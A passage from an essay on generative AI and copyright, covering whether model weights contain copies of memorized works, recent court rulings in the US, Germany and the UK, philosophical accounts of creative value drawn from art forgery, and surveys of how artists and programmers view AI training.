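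The increase is hard to interpret because the prompts also changed. The original model received general themes, while the fine-tuned one received questions from its own training set, each written to match a particular passage. PSALM also compares one passage with another, so it measures resemblance to a single work more than to a style found across many works. Scharrenberg and Sun say legal experts still have to check whether the scores track infringement.

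Programmers may be starting to write like the models, and for code this influence may matter more than the models' copying of programmers. The convergence in naming that Tamura and Tsugawa measured fits this idea but does not prove it. A stronger test would give the same task to similar programmers with and without an AI assistant and calculate for each group the chance that two people choose the same name, as Feitelson and colleagues did for programmers working alone. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite research that found a loss of variety in stories written with AI. If naming is also losing variety, a programmer's own habits would stand out less, even though nobody has had a name taken from them.

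### Do the weights contain a copy?

If Llama 3.1 contains a copy of a novel, downloading the model also copies the novel, even if nobody prompts the model to reproduce it. A court could in principle order the model file destroyed. Developers who publish their weights would face more legal risk than those who keep them on their own servers.

When Lemley and Cooper wrote, US courts had not decided whether a model is itself a copy of a work it can produce. The Copyright Act defines a copy as a material object in which a work is fixed, which means stable enough for someone to perceive or reproduce it for more than a passing moment. The form doesn't matter, so a film stored as ones and zeros is still a copy. A model is harder to classify because it may produce a work on one attempt and something else on the next.

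Lemley and Cooper expect courts to consider how easily a model can be made to output a work. Llama 3.1 70B reproduces the Harry Potter novel every time when prompted with a few words, so a court would probably say that the model contains it. The model does not output *Sandman Slim* even after thousands of attempts, so for legal purposes it does not contain that book. They are less sure about works that appear perhaps once in a thousand attempts. If the model contains that output, it seems to contain the other 999 as well, and a word processor would contain every book that someone could type with it. Lemley and Cooper acknowledge that the comparison is not exact, because the memorized text is far more probable than any of the other 999 outputs. They tentatively think that such a model holds the ingredients of a copy but not a copy.

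One odd consequence of this approach is that an unchanged file could become a copy because somebody found a better way to extract text from it. Lemley and Cooper accept that whether a file counts as a copy will depend on the state of extraction research. They would prefer a rule based only on what a model outputs, but they don't think current law allows it. Such a rule would suit developers, and Lemley has represented defendants in *Andersen*, *Kadrey* and another of these cases, though the article states that he had no clients as of July 2026.

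Haviv and colleagues, in a 2026 paper that Lemley and Cooper discuss, reject the whole inquiry. They compare extraction to reconstructing a picture from a brain scan, which may carry information about what a person saw but yields a picture only after a separate system processes it. Lemley and Cooper reply that extraction involves no separate system, since the model itself generates the text. They seem to be right on the facts, because a prompt of a few words cannot have supplied 304 pages.

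Courts in Munich and London reached opposite results in November 2025. In *GEMA v. OpenAI*, the Munich Regional Court ruled for GEMA, the German society that licenses music for songwriters. It held that memorizing song lyrics in a model's weights is reproduction, even if the lyrics exist there only as probabilities. According to Scharrenberg and Sun, it also held that the EU exception for text and data mining does not cover memorization, because that exception is for the preparatory copying that analysis requires. The court held the operator responsible, not the user who types the prompt, because the operator chooses the model's design and training data.

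In *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, the High Court in London held that Stable Diffusion is not itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The judgment refers to evidence that the weights do not directly store the pixels of the training images and that a single image has only a limited effect on them. The Munich court would probably not have considered the lack of direct storage decisive. The evidence about single images also describes an average, so it doesn't show what happens to a picture that appears many times in the training data.

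Lemley and Cooper's approach makes the two results easier to reconcile, since the cases concern different models and evidence. OpenAI's system had output the lyrics, which are short and appear on many websites. Still, the courts disagree in principle about whether a work can be present in a model as a set of probabilities.

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI's appeal was still pending on 31 July 2026, according to laut.de's *KI-Urteil* (2026). That day, the Munich court ruled largely in GEMA's favour against Suno, an AI song-generation company, in a dispute over "Forever Young", "Mambo No. 5" and four other hits. GEMA had alleged that Suno stored and used the songs in a way that made the results hard to tell from the originals, according to n-tv's *KI-Musikfirma Suno darf bestimmte Songs nicht mehr nutzen* (2026). Suno denied copying them directly but admitted using "Forever Young" during development.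 The court barred Suno from reproducing the songs or training on them without permission, but that ruling isn't final either.

Getty was due to ask the Court of Appeal in November 2026 to find Stability liable, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*. Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that, in an EU case, an adviser to the Court of Justice has suggested Google could be liable when its Gemini model's responses infringe copyright. That case is about outputs, so even if the judges follow the adviser, they may not decide whether the model's weights contain a copy.

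## Where the value of creative work lies

Even if courts agreed on whether a model's weights contain a copy of a novel, that would not settle what the novelist loses when a model writes an equally good one. That depends on what makes a novel valuable. There are at least three accounts of this, and they lead to different conclusions about her loss.

On the object account, value lies in features of the finished text or image, such as the quality of a line or the rhythm of a paragraph. If a model produces a picture that looks exactly like one of the illustrator's, the two are equally good. Her picture is no worse than before, but she can't charge as much for it because similar ones are now plentiful.

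On the use account, a work's value lies in what it does for the person who uses it. A cover helps to sell a book, and a factory uses the cylinder function to work out how much a tin holds. Samuelson and her co-authors took roughly this view of programs in 1994. A substitute does not have to resemble the original. The harbour picture can replace the illustrator's drawing if it sells as many books, so craft is easiest to replace on this account.

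On the achievement account, a work is valuable partly because somebody made it, with skill and under certain constraints. A model's picture is then not equivalent to the illustrator's, however closely the two match. This account comes closest to what people who grieve for their craft seem to mean, but it is also the hardest to defend, because the difference may be invisible.

### Van Meegeren's Vermeers

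Philosophers have argued about invisible differences mainly through forgery. Denis Dutton's *Artistic Crimes* retells the case of Han van Meegeren, a Dutch painter whom critics refused to take seriously. He planned to forge a Vermeer, let the experts praise it and then confess. He ground his own lapis lazuli for pigment, painted on old canvases, and used badger-hair brushes to avoid leaving a modern bristle in the paint. In 1937 an authority on Dutch painting called the result Vermeer's masterpiece. Van Meegeren made so much money from it that he kept quiet and forged more. He confessed only after the war, when he was on trial for selling a national treasure to the enemy.

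The writers Arthur Koestler and Alfred Lessing defended the object account. They thought the painting's merits as art could not have changed when van Meegeren confessed, because the paint had not changed. Koestler thought people were confused or snobbish if they paid a huge sum for an original but would not want a copy they couldn't tell from it.

Dutton replies with a story about a piano recording. Smith hears Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes* and marvels at the pianist's speed. Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording. Smith loses his enthusiasm, and Dutton thinks this is reasonable, because Smith was admiring what he thought a person had done with ten fingers.

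Dutton argues that every work of art is a performance, something its maker achieved, even if nobody saw the maker at work. Fifteenth-century Italian painters had to give the Virgin a red robe and a blue cloak. A viewer who knows this can see harmony between the two colours as the solution to a problem. On this view, forgery is wrong because it misrepresents an achievement. Van Meegeren did something difficult when he painted convincing imitations of seventeenth-century pictures in the twentieth century, but his achievement was different from Vermeer's.

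Dutton objects to listeners not knowing about electronic speeding-up, not to the use of machines. He thought the practice might one day become normal, and that listeners would then praise the engineers for it. Applied to AI, his argument supports honest labels and little more, and the illustrator still loses the commission to a labelled harbour picture.

The philosopher Kendall Walton, commenting on an early draft, made a point that bears more directly on AI. If God is all-powerful, making the Grand Canyon was hardly an achievement, and Walton thought the speeded-up recording had the same fault because "the result is too easy to be impressive". A harbour that a model produces in a few seconds seems to share that fault, although building the model was not easy.

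Suppose that a copyist reproduces a real Vermeer so exactly that no test will ever tell the two apart. On the object account, they are equally good. They are also equally useful, except to someone who wants to resell one. The achievement account does not clearly favor the original, because the copy still shows everything that Vermeer worked out about light and composition, much as any printed copy of a novel shows what the novelist did. Van Meegeren's pictures, by contrast, were new compositions, so they showed no achievement of Vermeer's.

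This reverses the priorities of copyright. A model that outputs the illustrator's market square stroke for stroke has probably infringed, though readers still see the decisions she made. When someone publishes the harbour under her name, readers credit her with decisions she never made, yet this may not infringe copyright.

Imitations can also change how people see the genuine work. Dutton, following a suggestion of Nelson Goodman's, thinks that van Meegeren's own mannerisms entered his fake Vermeers gradually, so that each accepted fake made the next one more plausible. Thousands of pictures in the illustrator's style could similarly blur readers' sense of what that style is.

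People sometimes admire forgers. Wolfgang Beltracchi sold fakes that ended up at Christie's and the Metropolitan Museum. Taylor (2021) reports in *Art Forgers and the Deconstruction of Genius* that viewers' comments were overwhelmingly admiring after *60 Minutes* covered him in 2014. The comments Taylor quotes praise Beltracchi for something he actually achieved, fooling the experts, so they don't support the object account.

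The philosopher David Davies goes further than Dutton. In *Art as Performance*, he identifies the artwork with the artist's act of making, so the painting is only what that act produced. Stock, in *On Davies' argument from relational properties*, objects that the facts he relies on can equally be facts about the product. A canvas can have the property of having been painted by Vermeer, just as a house can have the property of having survived a war. If she is right, someone can accept the achievement account and still think that a painting is an object.

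### Two identical functions

Suppose a company wants to pack tins of different sizes into boxes with less wasted space. A programmer spends a week on the problem, tries several methods that fail, and then writes twenty lines of code that work. A model given the same problem writes identical code in under a minute.

On both the object account and the use account, the two functions are worth the same, and the company overpaid for one of them. That seems right about the code, but the programmer also learned during the week which methods fail and why, and the company may need that knowledge when the tins change shape. The value of that knowledge lies in the programmer rather than the code, and it shrinks as models get better at explaining and repairing code.

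The functions differ on the achievement account because only one programmer struggled with the problem. That difference probably doesn't matter to the company. People go to museums partly to see what Vermeer achieved, but almost nobody opens a packing program to see what its programmer achieved. The difference does matter to the programmer, though. When Rinaldi complained that AI agents had spoiled problem-solving for him, he was describing the loss of an activity that better generated code would not restore.

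Dutton quotes the music theorist Leonard Meyer, who wrote that Beethoven's late style was a discovery that later composers can only imitate. Meyer thought such things can perhaps be done again, but not achieved again. This fits the generated function well if the model learned the method from the programmer's own code, but it fits badly if a second programmer who has never seen that code spends her own week on the problem and reaches the same lines, because she has surely achieved something even though she was not the first.

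Gregory Currie, who held a similar view before Davies, identified artworks with types of action, whereas Davies identifies them with particular acts. If two programmers reached the same function by the same steps, Currie's view would suggest that they had made one work, and Davies's that they had made two. On either view, it is hard to classify the generated function without knowing whose action produced it.

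### The same work with a different label

*Beauty Is Human* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) reviews experiments that test whether people care about a work's origin by showing everyone the same works and changing only the label. When researchers labelled paintings as AI-made instead of human-made, viewers liked them less and rated them as less beautiful, profound and valuable. The AI label also made the works seem less creative, especially to people who think that only humans can be creative. It lowered ratings even when viewers said they could not tell AI-made and human-made works apart. In another design, people rated an image without knowing its source, and their ratings fell once they learned that AI had made it.

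The object account cannot explain these results, since the object stayed the same, but it could still be right about how people ought to judge. Koestler would presumably have called the lower ratings snobbery, and there is some evidence of prejudice. *The Lovelace Test of Intelligence* (2025), another review, cites research by Hong and Curran in which people's attitude to AI art strongly influenced their ratings of works they believed AI had made.

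But when works aren't labelled, people often prefer the AI-made ones. In 2024 a blogger posted 50 pictures, 26 of them AI-generated, and asked readers which ones a person had made. More than 11,000 people took part, and the median score was 60%, where guessing would give 50%. The two pictures most often named as favourites were both AI-made. Among the respondents most hostile to AI art, 47% chose an AI-made favourite, compared with 60% of the most positive. In a separate experiment, 230 people rated ten poems without knowing who wrote them, and gave the AI poems higher marks. Chakrabarty and colleagues also found that readers often preferred AI imitations of well-known authors.

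Chen and colleagues reanalysed both datasets to see how liking a work relates to believing that a person made it. People who had picked a picture as their favourite were 22.1 percentage points more likely to judge it human-made, after adjusting for differences between respondents and between pictures. The link was positive for all 50 pictures and about as strong for AI-made pictures as for human-made ones. For the poems, each extra point on a seven-point quality scale went with a rise of 11.5 percentage points in the chance that a reader thought a human wrote the poem. The rating gap between poems that readers believed were human-written and those they believed were AI-written was about as large as the effect of telling readers who the author was.

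The direction of cause is unclear. People may enjoy a picture more because they think a person made it, or they may conclude that a person made it because they enjoy it. Readers rated each poem before judging its source, but they could have started guessing the source while reading.

Between a third and two fifths of respondents in every group, from the most hostile to AI art to the most favourable, loved an AI picture they mistook for human work. On Dutton's view, these respondents are like Smith, admiring a performance that never took place. Judging by the experiments, a label would correct the mistake and reduce their pleasure.

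People see some achievement in AI art. For *Public Opinions About Copyright for AI-Generated Art* (2024), Lima and Redmiles ran a competition in which some of 432 laypeople made images with an AI model and others evaluated them. Participants thought that making the images took creativity and effort, but not skill. They were most likely to credit authorship to the model's users and to the artists whose work had trained it. Illustrators take years to acquire their skill and would consider it most of their craft, so participants saw little of that craft in making AI images.

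### Do programmers and artists differ?

Surveys appear to show a large difference between the two groups. Stalnaker, Wintersgill and colleagues (2025) surveyed 574 software developers in early 2024 for *Developer Perspectives on Licensing and Copyright Issues Arising from Generative AI*. The table shows how the 554 who were familiar with AI coding tools said they would feel in three situations.

| Situation | Displeased | Neither | Pleased |
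|---|---|---|---|
| An AI tool trained on their code without permission | 28% | 41% | 31% |
| An AI tool wrote new code resembling theirs | 14% | 44% | 41% |
| Someone copied one of their prompts without permission | 23% | 50% | 27% |

Training without permission bothered twice as many respondents as resemblance did. Seventy percent thought developers should receive credit when someone copies their code, but only 35% thought they should receive money.

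Artists seem much less relaxed. *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (Jiang, Taylor and Agnew, 2026) reports a survey of 378 professionals conducted between October 2025 and January 2026. Of these, 99% disliked generative AI, 80% felt they were competing with it, and 54% said it had reduced their income.

The two samples exaggerate the contrast. Stalnaker and colleagues recruited people who had shown an interest in AI coding projects on GitHub. Jiang and colleagues relied heavily on the first author's contacts among artists, and they warn that people with strong negative views were probably more likely to respond.

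In an earlier survey of 459 artists, conducted in 2023, Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues found more divided opinions (*Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, 2024). About 62% saw AI models as a threat to art workers, 45% saw them as a positive development, and 22% held both views. Four fifths wanted developers to disclose their training data. *When Algorithms Meet Artists* (2025) covers 252 artists, apparently from the first wave of the same survey. Asked about AI artwork "in your style", about 44% thought it should be the original artist's property, and 36% disagreed.

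The games industry allows a fairer comparison, because programmers and artists there answer the same survey. The Game Developers Conference surveyed more than 2,300 professionals (GDC, 2026). According to 80 Level, 52% thought that generative AI was having a negative impact on the industry, up from 30% a year earlier and 18% the year before that. Outlook Respawn reports that this view was held by 64% of visual and technical artists, 63% of designers and 59% of programmers. The five-point gap between artists and programmers is small compared with the 34-point rise in negative views across the industry over two years.

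The conference's next survey, published in November 2026, found that 40% of respondents used generative AI at work and more than half still considered its effect negative (Lane, 2026, *40% of game developers use generative AI according to a new report*). Respondents also connected the technology with a loss of skills (PC Format, 2026, *40% twórców gier korzysta z generatywnej AI*). Use varies a good deal by country. A Japanese industry survey found that over 85% of developers there use AI, mainly for debugging (Haddick, 2026, *Over 85 Percent Of Japanese Game Developers Are Using AI*).

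If programmers do object less, one reason may be that they value code for what it does. A developer told Stalnaker and colleagues that "small pieces of code are rarely valuable in themselves" and that the whole program is what counts. This would explain why few minded a resemblance. It also fits the developer who was unhappy about the idea of a model training on his employer's private code, which could expose secret algorithms.

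Programmers also have a custom of sharing. One open-source developer was so used to others copying his code without notice that he felt nothing special about it. But the custom has conditions, and another developer said he would feel wronged if his code was free and the AI model was not. Artists in the survey by Lovato and colleagues had a similar attitude. About half said they did not need payment for training. The most common single answer, from 23%, was that they didn't need to profit but didn't want for-profit companies to profit from their art either.

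The third explanation is income. Pasquale, Malone and Ting (2025), in *Copyright, Learnright, and Fair Use*, warn that artists with a distinctive style may find it nearly impossible to sell new work in competition with very cheap substitutes. By contrast, AI tools made the developers surveyed in early 2024 more productive but did not yet replace their labour. Of those who used the tools, 58% named speed or productivity as a benefit, and several described the generated code as a draft that they had to correct.

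Income probably explains most of the difference. It accounts for the small gap in the games industry, where workers in all roles have worried about layoffs. It also implies that programmers will become more hostile as the tools improve. Opinion in the games industry has moved that way, although the yearly totals mix all roles and do not show why people changed their minds. Income does not explain why programmers with secure jobs grieve for the work itself. A survey that put Stalnaker and colleagues' questions to both programmers and artists, and asked how secure their jobs were, would help separate the explanations.

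Some buyers do pay for achievement. An illustrator told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI art had brought in more customers, because people care about handmade things. Another artist now records their working process to answer possible accusations of using AI, which would be pointless if buyers cared only about the finished picture. But there seem to be too few buyers who value handmade work to make up for the losses, since 90% of the artists in the survey said AI had reduced their opportunities to earn.

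### Creativity in the question

The law professor Mark Lemley argues in *How Generative AI Turns Copyright Upside Down* (2024) that AI is shifting human creativity from creating answers to asking the right questions. If a person supplies an idea and the model supplies the expression, copyright does not protect the person's contribution.

If a user briefly describes the illustrator's four features and asks for a harbour, the model places every mast and figure. Copyright has traditionally rewarded that kind of detailed work, and Lemley expects it to go unprotected when a machine does it.

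Lemley also thinks the test of substantial similarity will stop working as evidence of copying. Two people who type the same request may get quite different pictures, so different pictures do not show that neither person copied the other's request. By contrast, one developer surveyed by Stalnaker and colleagues remarked that two people can easily get nearly identical programs from a model without copying each other. Lemley concludes that courts may have to abandon the test or apply it in a fundamentally different way.

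One objection is that the split between question and answer is too sharp. Another developer in the same survey described giving a model a long source file and asking for a new routine in the same style. Such a request contains much of the developer's own expression. People also edit what they get back, which adds some of their own expression to the result.

A more serious objection is that people often find their ideas by working on the expression. The illustrator may discover only halfway through a drawing that the story is about the boat, and the programmer learned what the packing problem was by trying methods that failed. If so, people who hand the expression to a model may have fewer good questions to ask, and their creativity does not simply move into the question.

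Most programmers surveyed in early 2024 would not mind if someone copied one of their prompts, which is odd if their creativity now lies in prompts, as Lemley argues. But this is weaker evidence against him, because the answers may be out of date and programmers are often generous with their code too.

Irvin's philosophical paper *Appropriation and Authorship in Contemporary Art* (2005) gives Lemley some support. Irvin argues that artists who present other people's images as their own work are authors, and forgers are not, because artists bear ultimate responsibility for the objectives they pursue, while the nature of forgery sets the forger's main objectives. By that standard, someone who only types a request could be an author. A person who asks for a harbour in the illustrator's style, wanting only a convincing imitation, seems more like the forger.

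In an interview for AI lab TL;DR's *How Generative AI Disrupts Traditional Copyright Law*, Lemley said that the creativity of prompts might come to matter but that case law was "not there yet". He added that film studios and game companies that use AI to save money might be shocked to find that other people are free to copy their generated backgrounds. In that case, a studio that wants to own its backgrounds would still have a reason to pay someone to draw them.

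## Whether the copying claim can be separated from the claim about value

An illustrator can lose a commission to a model whose developer never copied her drawings, and a company can copy a programmer's code without costing him anything he cares about. If both things can happen, the two complaints are separate. The argument for separating them goes like this:

1. Infringement is the unexcused copying of protected expression.
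2. Much of what makes code and art valuable, such as behaviour, design, style and judgement, is unprotected.
3. A model can take either without the other.
4. So settling one claim does not settle the other.

Copyright law defines infringement, and the cases on bookkeeping forms and Cubism show how much useful and admired work the law doesn't protect. The claim that a model can take expression without value, or value without expression, needs more care, partly because "take" means something different in each case. Taking expression means copying it, while taking value means making what was valued cheap or common. If a model learns the illustrator's style, she can still draw as well as before, but she loses the price her style used to command, or the distinction of being one of the few people who could work in it.

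### Four test cases

Suppose a developer trains an image model only on licensed pictures, none of them by the illustrator. A publisher describes the four features of her style to the model and asks for a picture of a harbour. The model can probably produce it, because other artists have drawn harbours, crowds and ink lines. The illustrator has no copying claim because nobody has copied her pictures, but the publisher still doesn't hire her. She would be no better off if she had sold all rights in her work to a publisher who then licensed it for training, because that publisher would receive the fee.

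Licensed systems already exist or are on the way. The Copyright Alliance, in its brief in the OpenAI litigation, cites deals that Universal Music and Warner Music have made with Stability AI to develop music tools. A songwriter signed to neither company would find a licensed song generator just as hard to compete with as an unlicensed one.

In the reverse case, a developer downloads pirated novels and uses them to train a model that only answers questions about tax forms. The novelists have a strong complaint about copying but hardly any about value, because the model's answers are no substitute for their books.

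*Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action by authors against the maker of the Claude models, shows how a court can judge copying separately from a model's output. In 2025 Judge William Alsup called training on books "spectacularly" transformative, meaning that it served a very different purpose from the books. But according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), he held that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally but not on illegal copies. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, as Fortune's *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026) reports. The conduct at issue was downloading, storing and copying pirated books, according to *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) on Writer Beware, a blog for authors.

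An author can receive that payment whether Claude imitates her well, badly or not at all. A novelist who accepts the money may still face cheap imitations of her books. At the median cost that Chakrabarty and colleagues reported for imitating an author at book length, $3,000 would pay for about 37 manuscripts.

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín approved the settlement and entered final judgment on 20 July 2026, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). Thurrott's *U.S. Judge Approves Anthropic’s $1.5 Billion Settlement with Book Authors* reports that she noted the authors' claims were novel and that a loss at trial would have left them with nothing. Writer Beware mentions several appeals against the settlement. The deal sets no precedent, according to The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic’s $1.5bn book piracy settlement*,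 so other judges may rule differently on the pirated books.

A model might also reproduce, word for word, an eighty-line function that reads a settings file, including the original programmer's comments, variable names and layout. Unlike the cylinder function, this one probably meets copyright's low standard of originality. But thousands of programs contain a routine that does the same job, so nobody would pay extra for this one, and its author may be glad never to write another. She can still complain of copying even though she has lost almost nothing of value.

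The last case is a human apprentice who studies the illustrator's drawings for years and ends up drawing harbours in her manner. The apprentice has taken as much of her style as the model has, and many illustrators would be flattered. The US Department of Justice's *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), filed in support of OpenAI, gives the similar example of the writer Joan Didion. As a teenager she typed out Ernest Hemingway's stories to learn how the sentences worked, and she considered him her greatest influence. Hardly anyone would think that she wronged him.

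If people accept an apprentice taking her teacher's style, their objection to a model cannot only be that it takes a style. The rest of the objection seems to be mostly about quantity and price. An apprentice works slowly and has rent to pay, so she will charge something like what her teacher charges. She also keeps the craft alive. A model trained on the same drawings does neither, even if its developer paid for every one of them.

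### What is both protected and prized

Copyright protects some of what people value in creative work, including much of what readers like best in code. On Duan's theory, it covers the comments, names and ordering that help a reader, which careful programmers also take pride in. A model that outputs 2,000 lines with every name and comment intact copies both protected expression and craft, as does one that outputs the illustrator's market square with all eleven stalls.

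In these cases both complaints are about the same thing, but they call for different remedies. A licence fee would address the programmer's objection that a company copied her names. It would not give her a reason to choose names well if her colleagues have stopped reading code. A model can also make her skill less valuable without copying any names, by learning the habit of naming a quantity after part of a real object, which nobody owns.

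### Does training use expression?

Brauneis disputes the comparison with the apprentice. Human authors have no general exemption for copying in order to learn, and he notes that they usually pay, directly or indirectly, for most of the works they learn from. They buy a book, borrow one that a library bought, or read a site that sells advertising. Didion also copied when she typed out Hemingway's work, which would probably have been fair use, but somebody had presumably paid for the book she copied from.

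He also doubts that training is the machine equivalent of reading. Copyright doesn't restrict reading, and he thinks this rests on the assumption that readers have human limits, which training algorithms exceed. Unlike an algorithm, a person also likes some books more than others, remembers why, and acts on it.

Much of Brauneis's argument depends on the word "expression". Defenders of training often call it a "non-expressive use", and he finds three meanings of the word in the debate.

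- *Constitutive expression* is, roughly, the words, notes or lines that make up a work. Training uses it, because the procedure adjusts the model to predict those exact words. Human readers use it too.
- *Actionable expression* is, roughly, enough of a work to make a later one infringe. Training rarely uses that, but neither does human study. A rule based on this meaning would have to exempt all learning, even from a photocopied library novel.
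- *Felt expression* is whatever pleases or moves an audience. Only this meaning separates machines from students, because a computer feels nothing.

Brauneis thinks the law should ignore that last difference, because copyright protects what a work can teach as well as the pleasure it gives.

If Brauneis is right, copyright protects some of the value that seemed unprotected. The illustrator's drawings are worth something to anyone who wants to learn to draw as she does, and a developer who uses them for that purpose owes her for the lessons. But that payment is not compensation for the commissions she loses. Students who have paid for a course may go on to compete with their teacher, and a developer who has paid for a licence could compete with the illustrator. His argument therefore strengthens the copying claim without turning it into a claim about value.

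Bracha (2024), in *The Work of Copyright in the Age of Machine Production*, tries to separate the two concerns and takes nearly the opposite view of training. He thinks the question of fair use should never arise, whereas lawyers on both sides usually assume that copying works for training infringes unless fair use excuses it. Copyright gives rights in expression, and he argues that a copy uses no expression if nobody will ever read, watch or hear it. For copyright purposes, such a copy is "an irrelevant physical fact". On this view, a developer who copied the market square only to train a model would have done nothing that copyright covers, though a model that then output the market square might well infringe.

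Bracha reasons similarly about style, arguing that a creator's general manner is a kind of information that has always been outside copyright. He thinks artists who call imitation of their style infringement really fear that cheap pictures will displace them in the market for new works. Copyright has the narrower purpose of letting an artist recover the cost of creating a particular work. He takes worries about livelihood and the value of creativity seriously, but thinks copyright is a poor tool for addressing them.

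On Bracha's theory, lost value could never enter a case about training, so the copying claim could be fully separated from the claim about value. But the theory applies only to copies used solely for training. Anthropic also stored its pirated books, and people can read a stored library. The theory may also not cover a model that can recite a novel from its weights. Another difficulty is that the statute gives authors the right to reproduce a work "in copies", whether or not anybody looks at them. Brauneis, who counts Bracha among the scholars he is answering, would say that the theory relies on felt expression, the meaning of "expression" that he thinks the law should ignore.

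### Market harm as part of the copying claim

The judges in *Bartz*, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* all treated training as a question of fair use. Fair use excuses copying that would otherwise infringe, and its fourth factor is the effect on the work's market or value. The copying claim therefore depends partly on value, and a judge may have to know what an author has lost before deciding whether anyone infringed.

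If a chatbot gave readers most of a novel on request, the novel's sales would suffer, and everyone agrees that the fourth fair use factor, market harm, would count against the developer. The dispute is over market dilution, in which AI-generated works compete with the novel without copying any of it.

In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), Judge Chhabria agreed with Alsup that training is highly transformative. But he thought a model could still harm the market for the books it learned from by making it easy to produce and sell large numbers of competing books, even if none resembled the originals. He concluded that developers would generally need to pay copyright holders for training material. He acknowledged that such indirect harm had never made a difference in a case. It didn't in *Kadrey* either, which Meta won, because the plaintiffs had barely argued the point.

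The Copyright Office endorsed a similar theory in its report on training, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation*. A law review article, *Fair Use and the Origin of AI Training*, calls the theory new and untested. In a suit brought by the music publisher Concord, the *Amicus Curiae Brief of the Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), from the digital rights group EFF, contends that copyright does not recognize dilution as a harm. Lee (2025), a law professor, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that he disagreed with Chhabria about dilution and with Alsup about pirated books. He called both passages dicta, meaning remarks that were not necessary to decide the cases.

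The US Department of Justice now opposes the Copyright Office's theory as well. It argues that training and output are separate uses, and that a court has to judge each by itself. In its view, training cannot replace a book because it shows nothing to the public, and an output that shares no protected expression with the book competes with it only as any other book would. The department says that by Chhabria's logic, Didion would have been liable to Hemingway every time she published. It also argues that judges owe the Office's report no deference, and mentions that the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, is challenging her removal.

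The Didion example is weaker than it looks, because Chhabria was writing about a flooded market and one writer cannot flood the market for short stories. The department is also inconsistent about outputs. It refuses to count harm from a model's future outputs against training, but it counts the stories, songs and film scripts that people will write with the models as benefits of training. That undermines its argument for treating training and outputs as separate uses, but not its other point, that copyright has not protected authors against competition as such. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, makes the same point and broadly agrees with the department.

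A copying claim is also a poor remedy for dilution. Suppose a hundred crime novelists each sell 1,000 books a year, until competition from AI-written novels cuts each novelist's sales to 700. If the developer trained on the books of only sixty of them, the other forty have lost just as many sales but have no copying claim. If the sixty accept licence fees, they are compensated, but the AI novels stay on sale and nobody's sales recover.

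A court may ask what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became widespread, so an author might not have to show that copying her own book made the difference. Copying can also make the competition much stronger. In the experiment by Chakrabarty and colleagues, trained writers more often preferred the human passage when the model was given only instructions, but the AI passage when the researchers had fine-tuned the model on the author's books. An author whose imitators need her books has a better case than any of the hundred crime novelists, although newer models may need them less.

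### A substitute for Westlaw

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is so far the only case in which a US appeals court has ruled on whether AI training is fair use. The Third Circuit found the Westlaw headnotes original, then considered whether Ross could use them without permission to train its search engine. Ross argued that its use was different because its customers never saw a headnote. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the panel accepted that this was "arguably" a slight difference but paid more attention to the product. Westlaw uses headnotes to help people find relevant law, and Ross used them to build another tool for the same purpose. Judge Montgomery-Reeves called that "minimally transformative, at best".

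Ross could also have written its training questions from about ten million free judicial opinions. It used headnotes because they were quicker, and the court replied that "ease is not a justification for copying". Ross pointed out that it had taken only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, but the court was not persuaded, because each headnote is a complete work. The court decided the market harm factor in favor of Thomson Reuters because Ross was building a substitute for Westlaw. Ross's advertisements had compared the two products directly, and some law firms switched.

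That result is hard to reconcile with the Justice Department's position that an output with no protected expression cannot cause the relevant kind of harm. The court counted the damage to Westlaw's market even though Ross's users received only passages from public judicial opinions. The case is a less direct test of Bracha's theory because the people who drafted the training memos read the copied headnotes, although no customer did.

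*Ross* also illustrates the argument that the two claims can be separated. If the drafters had written their questions from the free opinions, Ross could probably have built much the same search engine, and Thomson Reuters would have lost much the same business but would have had no copyright claim.

The ruling against Ross may not apply widely. Jahner (2026), *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue*, written before the hearing, gives three ways in which Ross differs from the companies in the larger lawsuits: its system generates no text, the summaries it copied are not very creative, and it competes more directly with the plaintiff. Madigan (2026), who sides with rights holders in *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the decision as a warning to those companies. The Authors Alliance thinks the decision does fair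 use a disservice. Ross had until 3 November 2026 to seek a rehearing, according to PayAuthors' *Third Circuit gives ROSS Intelligence until Nov. 3 to seek rehearing* (2026). In its petition, Ross argues that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question", Law360 reports.

### The OpenAI litigation

The next major ruling may come from Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that a dozen similar cases against OpenAI and Microsoft were combined in his court in April 2025, including suits by the Authors Guild and the *New York Times*. In September 2026 the parties asked him to decide without a trial whether training on copyrighted works is fair use. The defendants say their models learn from the works and do not reproduce them. The publishers make both complaints, saying that the companies copied without a licence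 and that they built products that compete with the publishers' own. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reports that publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works.

On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders, and the motions were still pending several days later. The Justice Department's filing appears to be the first by the US government in any of these cases, according to Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026). The filing is only advice, which the judge can ignore.

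The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, supports neither side in the case. It thinks that training the models was probably fair use, but that ChatGPT's fetching of web pages and reproducing them in its answers probably is not. A ruling along those lines would protect publishers against a chatbot that reproduces their articles, but it would not help a journalist whose newspaper stops hiring because readers are content with a summary in new words.

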